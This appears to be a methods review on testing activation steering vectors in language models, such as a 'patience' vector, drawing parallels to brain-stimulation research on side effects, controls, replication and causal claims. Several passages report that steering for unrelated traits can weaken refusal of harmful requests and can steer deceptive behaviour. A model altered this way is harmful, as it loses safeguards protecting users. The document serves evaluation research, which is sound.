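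Ong and colleagues also tested the common assumption that two steering vectors will interfere only if they point in similar directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several adjustments. It can't do much better, because each pair of vectors has a single cosine similarity, while the effect of steering with the first on the second's target behavior often differs from the reverse. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Researchers disagree about whether similarity to a model's refusal direction predicts changes in refusal. It didn't in this experiment, so low similarity doesn't justify skipping tests for side effects.

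The forecasting method does better by following the vector through the model. From ordinary, unsteered text, the researchers learned a linear map W, which predicts activations four or five layers later from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

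A positive number means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative number means that steering should weaken it. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Ong and colleagues overstate the case when they call side effects largely predictable. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, and this covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect well. Measurements on separate sets of prompts agreed far better, so noise in the scores explains little of the disagreement between predicted and measured effects. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour the researchers measured, and each behaviour's average sensitivity in the existing matrix identified the largest effects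 better than the forecast did. The scores are also uncertain, because a human rater agreed well enough with the automatic judge on only four of 15 behaviours. Researchers can use the forecast to help decide what to test, but they still need to measure the side effects directly.

### The price of a stronger effect

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines how side effects grow as steering becomes more effective. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma 2 models. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures in seven dimensions. One dimension is how clearly the model expresses the intended concept. Three cover side effects on language quality, on abilities such as maths and general knowledge, and on safety and reliability. The other three are how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method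 needs, and how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

Side effects generally increased with the strength of the intended effect. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also having worse side effects, averaged over 11 measures. The table shows three methods in the smaller model. A-PSR is a version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, and difference of means is the kind of vector that Mráz and Shenk used. The scores run from 0 to 2, and the second figure in each cell is for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

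| Method | Gain in concept expression (English / other) | Loss of relevance (English / other) | Loss of fluency (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Even in English, the difference-of-means vector reduced relevance nearly as much as it increased expression. In other languages, it increased expression by the same amount, but the loss of relevance was more than twice as large as in English. A researcher who tests a vector only on prompts like those used to build it could therefore badly underestimate its side effects.

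These results may not carry over fully to patience. Most of the concepts in SteerScope are things a model can mention, and an answer that keeps bringing up an unrelated topic becomes less relevant. A patience vector only has to change which option the model recommends. Researchers should also report each of the 11 measures separately, because the average can hide a serious loss. If a vector lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 66 percentage points and changed nothing else, the average damage would be 0.06, half of what A-PSR caused in the larger model.

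Weak steering occasionally raised scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. Such gains are also off-target effects and should be reported alongside the losses.

### A battery for a patience vector

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measure time preference with forced choices because these separate preference from effort, attention and planning. A steering vector could still change those other functions, so each needs its own test. The table lists a minimum set of tests.

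| Function | Why a patience vector might change it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk preference | A later payment is also a less certain one | Gambles that pay out at once |
| Caution | Long-term training answers often favour prevention | Warnings on harmless requests, and emergencies that call for immediate action |
| Refusal | Vectors for other traits have changed it | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful |
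| Factual accuracy | A large vector may disturb recall or the sense of how long things take | General knowledge, durations and unit conversions |
| Verbosity | Long-term answers tend to be more elaborate | Length and detail of free answers |
| Planning | The vector may alter how a model plans as well as how long it will wait | Multi-step plans, and tasks that need only one step |

A change in how the model treats risk is the off-target effect easiest to confuse with a change in patience. Suppose that a model maximizes expected payment and assumes a 0.1% chance each day that the payer disappears. The chance of still being paid after a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, so the model would be indifferent between a sum now and 1.44 times as much in a year. A vector that made the model ignore this risk would lower the indifference multiplier to 1 without changing its time preference. Gambles with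 no delay would show whether the model's attitude to risk had changed, and repeating some of the money questions with guaranteed payment would show whether its estimate of the payer's reliability had changed.

The tests should check for too much caution as well as too little. In Mráz and Shenk's questions without time words, the long-term answers are often preventive and systemic, while the short-term ones are reactive. Their vector separates these answers fairly well, so steering with it may lead a model to recommend a redesign after a system failure while the damage is still spreading. The tests should therefore include questions about gas leaks, chest pains and reports due tonight, where a sensible adviser would recommend acting at once however much they valued the future.

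*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for traits unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The battery should therefore test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, even though refusal seems unrelated to patience. It should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

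Testing for changes in verbosity requires open questions with no length limit. Mráz and Shenk told their model to answer the money questions in a few words, which would hide any tendency to write more. Length also affects how a judge scores other qualities, so researchers should report it alongside every score based on free text.

Planning is the only function here that has already been tested with a patience vector, on travel requests. Adding tasks that need only one step would show whether the vector makes a model plan unnecessarily. The whole battery of tests should be run with the vector added and with it subtracted, at the strength used for the main result, and partly in a second language.

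Some changes will be hard to classify as intended or off-target. A more patient model might recommend a longer course of study or a larger pension contribution, and that may be what the researcher wanted. Before testing, the researcher should write down which changes would be part of the intended effect, which would be harmless and which would rule out the vector.

### Why the battery must come before the results

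The numbers from Ong and colleagues show how many off-target effects a researcher can hide by choosing tests after seeing the results. If a vector changes a third of all other behaviours, and a researcher picks six of them at random beforehand, the chance that all six are unaffected is about 9%. If it changes half, the chance is under 2%. These figures treat the behaviours as independent, which isn't quite true. But a researcher who first measures all 66 other behaviours will find at least 30 that a typical vector doesn't change, and can easily report just six of those. Ong and colleagues avoided this by fixing their list in advance and keeping every behaviour on it.

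Tuning causes a related problem. When a measure is used to choose the steering strength, a good score on it is partly a result of that choice. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using only concept expression, relevance and fluency. Their other nine measures of side effects were not used in the choice, so they are a fairer test. Raj's results show why such measures matter, because they include a drop in school maths, which the capability budgets did not cover.

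A patience battery therefore needs both new questions about the functions used to choose the layer and strength, and at least one or two whole functions that were not used in that choice. The forecasting method can help choose these additional functions because it requires only unsteered text, so it can suggest likely side effects before anyone has seen a steered answer.

The researcher also has to decide in advance what would count as no change. In the orbitofrontal experiment, volunteers' scores on a working memory test didn't differ significantly between real and sham stimulation, but with 21 people in each arrangement, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. It is better to set a margin, such as a drop of no more than two percentage points in how often the model refuses harmful requests, and to require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. If steering changes 5% of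 the model's decisions, equally often in each direction, this takes about 480 requests even though the measured change is zero.

Running many tests also produces false positives. Six functions tested in two directions make 12 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold the chance of at least one false positive is 46% if the comparisons are independent. Ong and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. A researcher with only 12 comparisons could instead use new questions to repeat any test that shows a change, and publish both results.

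A fixed battery of tests can detect only the changes its designers thought of. To look for others, researchers can give people pairs of ordinary conversations, one from the steered model and one from the unsteered model, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe any differences they notice. Each reported difference is a hypothesis that the researchers can add to the battery and test on new conversations.

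## Repeating the result in new samples and settings

Even if an effect passes all of these checks, it may be specific to the volunteers, questions or model that the researcher used. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment with different ones. In repeated experiments stimulating the DLPFC, they have found that some results recur and others change direction.

### The stimulation record

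In their review, Moro and colleagues listed 18 results on how TMS affects discounting, half of them from groups of 18 people or fewer. The next table shows the DLPFC results, with group sizes in brackets. Besides the experiments by Figner and Ballard, it covers work led by Essex, Cho, Zack, Yang, Sheffer, Teti Mayer and Schluter. "Steeper" means people became less patient.

| Experiment | Protocol | Left DLPFC | Right DLPFC |
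|---|---|---|---|
| Figner, 2010 | 1 pulse per second | Steeper (18) | No change (19) |
| Essex, 2012 | 1 pulse per second, also over parietal cortex | Steeper (16) | Shallower (16) |
| Ballard, 2018 | 1 pulse per second | Steeper, mainly for large sums (15) | Steeper, mainly for large sums (12) |
| Cho, 2010 and 2012 | Continuous theta burst | Not tested | Shallower (7 and 8) |
| Zack, 2016 | Theta burst | Not tested | No change (9 men with a gambling disorder) |
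| Yang, 2018 | Intermittent theta burst | No change (23) | Not tested |
| Sheffer, 2013 | High frequency | Shallower (47 smokers) | Not tested |
| Teti Mayer, 2019 | 10 pulses per second | No change (20 people with depression) | Not tested |
| Schluter, 2019 | High frequency | Not tested | No change (40 people with alcohol use disorder) |

Slow stimulation of the left DLPFC made people less patient in all three experiments that tested it. This is the most consistent finding in the table, although Ballard and colleagues found no reliable change for sums as small as those in Figner's experiment. One sentence in the review reports that slow left-sided stimulation lowers discount rates, but this must be an error. The review's own table shows that it raises them, and *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* reports the same effect in its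 account of Figner's experiment.

On the right side, slow stimulation had no effect in one experiment, made people more patient in another and made them less patient in a third. Essex and colleagues also stimulated the parietal cortex, which might explain their result, but Figner and Ballard used the same pulse rate on the same region and still got different results. According to *Non-invasive brain stimulation can induce paradoxical facilitation*, Cho's volunteers were more patient after a much faster and shorter protocol than after either sham or intermittent theta burst stimulation on the same side. Those are good comparisons, but the study had only seven participants.

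The tDCS results look more consistent. Of the 12 results the review lists with the anode over the left DLPFC, eight show less discounting, four show no change and none shows more. Of the seven with the anode on the right, two show less discounting and five show no change. *Modulating Activity in the Prefrontal Cortex Changes Intertemporal Choice for Loss* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2019) had 60 people choose between losses at different times, so its result is weak evidence about waiting for rewards. Without it, seven of the 11 left-sided results show less discounting.

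In *Anodal Stimulation of the Left DLPFC Increases IGT Scores*, 41 male students received either real or sham stimulation of the left DLPFC, and real stimulation lowered k. Twenty of them later came back for the condition they had missed. This helps check that the effect comes from the stimulation rather than from differences between people, but it doesn't test the effect in anyone new. The researchers studied the right side in a separate group of 49, for whom the review lists no change. Showing that the two sides differ would require comparing them directly, because the second experiment may have missed an effect.

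A meta-analysis of 33 stimulation studies gives a better summary than a count. It estimated that excitatory stimulation of the left DLPFC made people more patient by about half a standard deviation (standardised difference in discounting −0.51, interval −0.81 to −0.21). The interval excludes zero, but it reflects only chance variation in the included studies and does not account for unpublished experiments that found no effect.

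### Why small experiments exaggerate

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Suppose stimulation reduces discounting by half a standard deviation, and a researcher compares n stimulated people with n people who receive sham stimulation. The estimated effect varies by chance from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of about √(2/n). With 18 people per group, the standard error is 0.33, and an estimate has to exceed about 0.68 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Because the true effect is 0.5, the experiment reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate.

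| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.94 | about 1.2 |
| 18 | 31% | 0.68 | about 0.9 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 | about 0.56 |

If the true effect were 0.5 and journals published only the significant experiments with 18 people per group, the published effects would average about 0.9. Pooling dozens of these experiments would give a narrow interval around 0.9. Meta-analysts look for this bias by plotting each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter evenly around the large ones, so a shortage of small studies with weak effects suggests that some are missing. A lopsided plot can have other causes, such as stronger stimulation in the smaller studies. Given the sample sizes in this field, the estimate of −0.51 is more likely to overstate the effect than to understate it. If the true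 effect is at the weak end of the interval, 0.21, an experiment needs about 360 people per group for 80% power.

Testing each person with and without stimulation is more efficient than comparing separate groups, because stable differences between people cancel out. But with only seven people, the average change must still be at least 0.92 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to be statistically significant.

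Small samples also make it hard to interpret a null result. Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues (2014), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether tDCS helps people plan ahead in a game with changing rewards. They found no effect in 22 people, each tested with real and sham stimulation. They estimated their power at 60% or more, which leaves up to a 40% chance of missing a real effect. The true power may be lower, because they took the expected effect size from published experiments, where reported effects tend to be too large. Their better evidence for the null result is a comparison of statistical models, which favoured the one with no stimulation effect.

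### Two attempts that settled little

In *Pre-frontal stimulation does not reliably increase reward responsiveness*, Hadden, Penny and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate a 2013 experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which high-frequency TMS over the left DLPFC had made 18 people more responsive to reward. The target and method were similar to those in the impatience experiments, though the task didn't measure patience. Volunteers judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth, a difference of 1.5 millimetres. One kind of mouth earned money three times as often as the other, and the researchers measured how strongly volunteers favoured the answer that paid more often.

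Hadden and colleagues preregistered the experiment, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. They used a Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the hypothesis of an effect predicts the data than the hypothesis of no effect. They would count a value above 6 as support for an effect and a value below 1/6 as support for no effect. In the 30 people they analysed, the bias was 0.25 lower after real stimulation than after sham, whereas Ahn and colleagues had found it 0.14 higher. The Bayes factor was 0.70, which is inconclusive by the researchers' own thresholds, although the abstract describes it as evidence for no effect.

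The new experiment had more people than the original, but its standard error was three times as large (0.187 compared with 0.063). Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.13, which just excludes Ahn's estimate but not a smaller benefit. Hadden and colleagues also changed the protocol to intermittent theta burst, with 1,620 pulses, because clinics increasingly use it to treat depression. Experiments on the motor cortex have shown that a long run of intermittent pulses can suppress tissue instead of exciting it. The original finding may have been wrong, or the new protocol may have had a different effect. Repeating the original protocol before changing it would have separated these explanations.

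A repeat can also succeed in part. *Stimulating human prefrontal cortex increases reward learning* reports an attempt to replicate its main finding with 20 people. People again learned faster from wins during stimulation, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). The effect no longer outlasted the stimulation, and the more specific patterns from the first experiment did not reappear. Based on the power calculation, we should expect a weaker second result when the first experiment was small.

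The most recent test of discounting used alternating current. Marson and Cona (2026), in *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, applied it over both sides of the DLPFC at 22 cycles per second. Thirty-three people had a real and a sham session a week apart. Marson and Cona expected stimulation to make people more patient. Instead, participants were less patient on average under real stimulation, with a mean logarithm of k 0.345 higher than under sham, a standardised difference of 0.29 (p = 0.046). Correcting for the number of outcomes raised the p-value to 0.06, and adding further control variables raised it to 0.08. The paper's highlights list steeper discounting as a finding, but its title and abstract report no change in discounting.

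Neither version describes the evidence well. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.68, so the data are consistent with almost no effect and with a substantial one. Changing the p-value from 0.046 to 0.06 barely alters this. Marson and Cona did not preregister their analysis, so nobody can check which p-value they would have treated as decisive.

Two features of the experiment add to the doubt. The volunteers correctly guessed which session used real stimulation 73.6% of the time. Expectations could easily influence a choice between sums of money, but Marson and Cona adjusted for these guesses only in their other tasks, arguing that placebo effects don't apply to a task without right answers. The volunteers also had to press a key every two minutes while answering the questions about money. Stimulation improved the timing of their key presses, so it may have changed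 how much attention they paid to the choices.

### What counts as one observation

The p-value of 0.046 may also be too low. Marson and Cona calculated it with 163 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test has, although only 33 people took part. Each person contributed six discount rates, one for each of three sums in each of two sessions. The statistical model allowed patience to vary between people, but not the effect of stimulation. If that effect does vary, the three rates from one session partly repeat the same response and provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

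The unit of replication is whatever has to vary before a result can be generalised. For a claim about people, that unit is the person. A thousand trials with one volunteer can measure that volunteer's response very precisely, but they give almost no information about how the next volunteer will respond. A thousand prompts to one language model have the same limitation. Suppose that researchers test M models with P different prompts each. The uncertainty in the average steering effect is then

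variance = σ²(models) / M + σ²(prompts) / (M × P)

where σ(models) is how much the effect varies between models and σ(prompts) is how much it varies between prompts within a model. Let these be 10 and 40 percentage points. One model with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 10.1 points, while ten models with 100 prompts each give 3.4 points for the same number of answers. With a single model, even a million prompts would leave the standard error at 10.

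A single model differs from a single volunteer in that many people may use copies of it, so a finding about Qwen3-32B alone can be useful. For that finding, the prompt is the right unit of analysis. A claim about language models in general needs several models, preferably from different developers. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B are closely related rather than independent, because they come from the same developer and generation.

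The ranges that Mráz and Shenk give for their randomly drawn answers, such as a multiplier of 15.20 ± 0.94 at layer 32 and a strength of −128, show how much the result changes when the same model answers the same questions again. They don't show how much it would change with new questions, a rebuilt vector or another model. All 768 money questions at each setting also use the same sentence, with only the sums and the delay changed. If the vector happens to work better with that wording than with others, this will affect all 768 answers.

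### Averages that hide reversals

Variation between prompts has been a known problem since at least 2024, when Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for many behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that, in those tests, some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and others moved in the opposite direction.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun examined these failures in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The vectors worked on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. Braun compared the model's raw scores for the two answers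 instead of sampling answers, so random sampling did not cause these reversals.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions. The vectors still performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same sets of questions. With every kind of prompt, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same figures from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

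Reversals matter for a patience vector because someone who asks a steered model for advice gets one answer, not the average. In Mráz and Shenk's results, only about 7% of the classified answers were short-term when the vector was added at layer 44, so at most about seven questions in 100 can have switched from long-term to short-term. More may have moved toward the short-term answer without switching. Publishing the change in log-odds for every question, with the share that moved the wrong way, would show how many did.

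### Predicting which vectors will fail

Researchers would save time if they could recognise a weak vector before steering with it. Braun found two warning signs in the activations used to build the vectors. One is disagreement between the examples: steering was less reliable when the difference vectors from individual pairs pointed in scattered directions. The other is overlap along the steering direction, which Braun measured with

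d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets of answers along that direction and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A low d′ means that the sets overlap. Sets of questions with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the average difference by the total variance within the two sets of answers. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. In simulated activations where they knew the true direction, vectors with a higher ratio were closer to that direction (rank correlation 0.91), which suggests that weak vectors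 fail because they are poor estimates of the right direction.

Part of the correlation could come from differences in vector length. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined steerability as the change in the model's answers per unit of the multiplier. Unless researchers rescale their vectors to the same length, a longer vector changes the activations more at the same multiplier, and it also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Repeating the analysis at equal relative strength would show how well the ratio still predicts steerability.

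Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. Fifty behaviours are enough to rule out a correlation near 0.76, but the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the variation within each group, so a large but noisy difference counted as good separation. They also measured success by the behaviour's average score, not by the change that steering caused, so a useless vector could score well if the model already showed the behaviour. The evidence from Braun and from Bhattarai and Alhanai is closer to the practical question. Their measures are worth calculating before an experiment because they can justify discarding a vector, but they cannot replace testing it.

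The kind of behaviour also mattered in the 50-behaviour study. An automatic judge scored how well responses expressed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

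Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is mildly encouraging for steering patience, which is more like a personality trait than an impersonation of Marie Curie. But the steered responses were much less relevant to the question, with an average score of 44, compared with about 80 for prompting. The researchers tested 1,000 prompts per behaviour, but used only one model and one layer, so their results don't show that the same ranking would appear in other models or layers.

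### Designing the repeat

Some evidence comes from models other than Qwen3. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards and away from short-sighted answers. Raj's frozen settings for several behaviours, including short-sightedness, generally kept their effect on new questions in four models. Neither study measured an indifference multiplier, so the evidence for an effect on trade-offs between money and time still comes only from Qwen3-32B. The table lists ways to extend that evidence, starting with the test that needs the fewest resources.

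| What changes | How to test it | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | At least 20 paraphrases of the money question, with a separate result for each | The vector suits one template |
| Training examples | Several vectors, each from new pairs of answers by different writers | The effect depends on particular examples |
| Task | Choices about work, health or study time, as well as money | The vector affects talk about money, not patience |
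| Reasoning | The same questions with written reasoning switched on | The effect disappears when the model deliberates |
| Model | At least five model families, with a new vector for each | The result is a fact about Qwen3 |

Rebuilding the vector from new examples is a stricter test than resampling the old ones. Braun found that a vector built from 150 examples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. But the 150 were drawn from the same 500, which makes the two vectors more alike than if they had been built from separate examples. Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects, so researchers should compare the multipliers that the rebuilt vectors produce.

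Written reasoning can change a model's patience without any steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-4B more biased towards immediate rewards but made Qwen3-8B more patient. Mráz and Shenk switched reasoning off. They steered every generated token, so a model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens before answering would receive far more steering than one that answered in five. Researchers should therefore also test steering with reasoning switched on, applying the vector throughout the reasoning in one test and only to the final answer in another.

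When researchers test new wordings and tasks in the same model, they can keep the vector, layer and strength unchanged. A vector from Qwen3 has no meaning in the activations of a Llama model, so in a new model they have to keep the same training examples, rule for choosing a layer and strength relative to the residual stream. If they adjusted these in each new model until steering worked, success could reflect the repeated attempts as much as the method.

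Five families is a minimum because agreement among fewer could too easily arise by chance. If a recipe had no consistent effect and its direction in each family were a coin toss, all five would move in the predicted direction only about 3% of the time. With three families, all would do so 12.5% of the time.

Before running the steered models on the test questions, researchers should publish the direction of the effect they predict, the pattern they expect across delays, the smallest change in the multiplier that would matter, and the main analysis, including its unit of replication. They should also say how they will treat answers that the scoring program can't classify, and which results would count as a failure. Preregistration is easier to undermine with a model than with volunteers, because a researcher can run the experiment privately overnight and then register the version that worked.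 It is safer for a separate team to write the test questions and withhold them until the settings are public.

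## What evidence each claim about steering requires

The number of controls, side-effect tests and repeats an experiment needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For example, someone who reports only that a vector changed some answers doesn't need to compare it with hundreds of random vectors. Hartwigsen, Bergmann and colleagues argue in *How to design a NIBS study in the cognitive domain* that the right controls for a brain stimulation study also depend on its goals.

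| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vector changes answers on one task | The same questions with and without steering, and a difference larger than chance would produce | No difference on new questions of the same kind |
| 2. The change is due to this direction | A larger effect than control vectors that disturb the model equally, including vectors for rival meanings | Unrelated or rival vectors work as well |
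| 3. The preference changes across measures | The predicted pattern across delays, in the model's own choices, its advice and its actions | The change appears in only one format, or is just as large with no delay |
| 4. The preference can be set reliably within a stated range | A setting fixed in advance that produces the intended multiplier on independent prompts, with few reversals and little damage | The setting misses its target, or reversals exceed the stated rate |
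| 5. The model itself uses this direction when it chooses | Changing the model's own activity along the direction, by amounts that occur naturally, changes its choices | Choices stay the same when that activity changes |

A result in the last column refutes a claim only if the experiment could have detected the effect.

The first four claims build on one another, but the fifth doesn't depend on the fourth. A vector could reliably control a model's answers through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Conversely, a model might use a direction that also serves so many other purposes that nobody can steer along it precisely.

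### From an intervention to a mechanism

Many brain stimulation studies rest on a simple argument: the researchers stimulated a region, behaviour changed, and so the region contributes to the behaviour. Bergmann and Hartwigsen (2020), in *Inferring Causality from Noninvasive Brain Stimulation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, call this somewhat naive and replace it with a chain of five steps:

1. The device produces an electric field in the brain.
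2. The field changes the activity of neurons in the target region.
3. The change spreads to connected regions.
4. The altered activity disturbs or helps the computation that the task requires.
5. The altered computation changes people's responses.

A conclusion about what a brain region does holds only if every step from stimulation to response occurs and nothing else explains any of those steps. Researchers typically control the stimulator and observe the responses, but they don't observe the steps in between. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2021) concludes that repetitive TMS alone can't support strong inferences about what the targeted region directly causes.

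Steering involves a similar causal chain. The researcher adds a vector, the residual stream changes, later layers respond, the model weighs amount against delay differently, and its answer changes. A researcher can measure every step except the change in weighing, because nobody has yet identified the activations in which Qwen3 weighs amount against delay.

Hu and colleagues propose distinguishing information that a model represents, which a probe can detect, from information that it uses. They also distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. To establish a component's role, they recommend first stating the role and then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects, and which later quantities should and should not change. For a patience vector, one prediction might be that steering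 changes how much weight the model gives to the delay but doesn't change how it represents the two sums of money.

The first four claims in the table concern causal relevance. The fifth requires evidence that the model uses the direction. A claim about what the direction does also requires evidence of its role.

### Published and proposed thresholds

These principles cover what to test but not how large an effect has to be. A few papers have set numerical thresholds, each for its own experiment, so they are precedents rather than agreed standards. The rows marked "proposed" are suggestions for experiments on patience. A researcher can choose other values, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

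| Claim | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 95% interval for the change lies above zero on new questions | Published by Raj |
| 2 | The effect beats each family of control vectors at a corrected p below 0.01, with KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 for every vector | Published by Luo and colleagues |
| 2 | Vectors for urgency and abstraction have less than half the effect | Proposed |
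| 3 | The multiplier moves the predicted way at every delay of 30 days or more, in both choices and advice | Proposed |
| 4 | The loss on every protected task stays within 1, 3 or 5 points, including its 95% interval | Published by Raj |
| 4 | The multiplier is within 20% of a value predicted in advance | Proposed |
| 4 | No reversals occur in 300 independent prompts | Proposed |
| 5 | Activity along the direction carries at least half the effect of the whole residual stream | Proposed |

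The threshold for the second claim determines how many control vectors a researcher needs. Luo and colleagues began with 100 per family and found that no steering vector could have reached the threshold of 0.01. Even a vector that beat all 100 would have had a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.03 after correcting for three families. They needed roughly 300 per family to make a corrected p-value of 0.01 possible.

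For the third claim, lesion research offers a stricter standard than the one in the table. *Methods matter* describes the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but not B, and damage to another area impairs B but not A. A researcher could steer a model separately with a patience vector and a risk vector, and test each on choices about delayed payments and choices about immediate gambles. If the patience vector changes only the choices about delay, the choices about gambles may simply be harder to influence. Finding that the risk vector changes only the choices about gambles would rule out that explanation.

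Steering vectors often don't support the third claim. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vector on independent questions. Its effect on the scores for the two answers carried over only in Qwen, and its effect on accuracy didn't carry over in any of the cases they had selected. Raj found that settings that had satisfied every benchmark limit still had uneven effects on free-form text.

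The 20% tolerance for the fourth claim requires more closely spaced reward ratios than researchers have used so far. If a model switches to the later reward somewhere between two tested ratios, the best estimate of the switching point is their geometric mean. That estimate can be off by a factor of up to the square root of the larger ratio divided by the smaller. Keeping the error within 20% therefore requires neighboring ratios to differ by a factor of no more than 1.44, so covering the range from 1 to 100 takes 14 ratios. Mráz and Shenk used eight, and their two largest were a factor of ten apart.

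### What 300 prompts without a reversal show

Someone who relies on a steered model also needs to know how often steering will do the opposite of what they intended. Call it a reversal when steering towards patience makes the model switch from the later reward to the sooner one. If a researcher tests n independent prompts and finds none, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

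(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If steering reverses none of 300 answers, the 95% upper limit on the reversal rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no reversals in 300 prompts. That limit may be good enough for a writing assistant, but a service that answers a million such questions could still give up to 10,000 reversed answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts with no reversals. Allowing for one reversal while keeping the 1% limit requires 473 prompts.

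Only prompts whose answers steering could reverse count towards the total. Steering towards impatience can't reverse an answer if the unsteered model takes the money now. In Mráz and Shenk's layer-40 experiment, the unsteered model recommended the later sum in 54.7% of answers, so steering could have reversed the answers to only about 420 of the 768 money questions. At that rate, a researcher needs about 550 questions to find 300 with reversible answers.

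The calculation also assumes that each prompt is a separate draw from the range of prompts that the claim covers. Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information. A common approximation for their worth is

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. The table applies it to 300 prompts made from ten templates, with 30 versions of each and no reversals.

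| Correlation within a template | Independent prompts they are worth | Highest plausible reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without reversals gives no information about ρ, because it has no failures whose clustering a researcher could measure. The changes in log-odds can provide a rough estimate of ρ, but writing 300 separate prompts is safer.

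All 768 of Mráz and Shenk's money questions come from one template, so they count as a single observation about wording. Even if none had reversed, that would be one success, which is compatible with failure on up to 95% of other wordings.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Adding a vector can't establish the fifth claim, because the vector may put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. A better test uses the model's own activity. The researcher takes two prompts that differ only in the delay, such as $150 in 30 days and $150 in ten years, each against $100 now. They run both, then rerun the first while replacing only the part of its residual stream that lies along the steering direction:

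h₁ ← h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁) · u] u

Here h₁ and h₂ are the residual streams for the two prompts at the same layer and token, and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The researcher compares this partial replacement with replacing the whole stream. If the full replacement lowers the log-odds of waiting by 4 and the partial one by 3, the direction carries about three-quarters of the effect. That would be a large share for one direction, since in a model like Qwen3-4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 0.04% of the squared difference between two streams.

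Researchers can use the same data to measure how far steering departs from the model's normal operation. Suppose the two prompts differ by 5 units along u, but the researcher needs a steering strength of 100 to change the model's choices. The steering is then 20 times as large as the natural difference, so the model may be responding to something other than the signal it normally uses.

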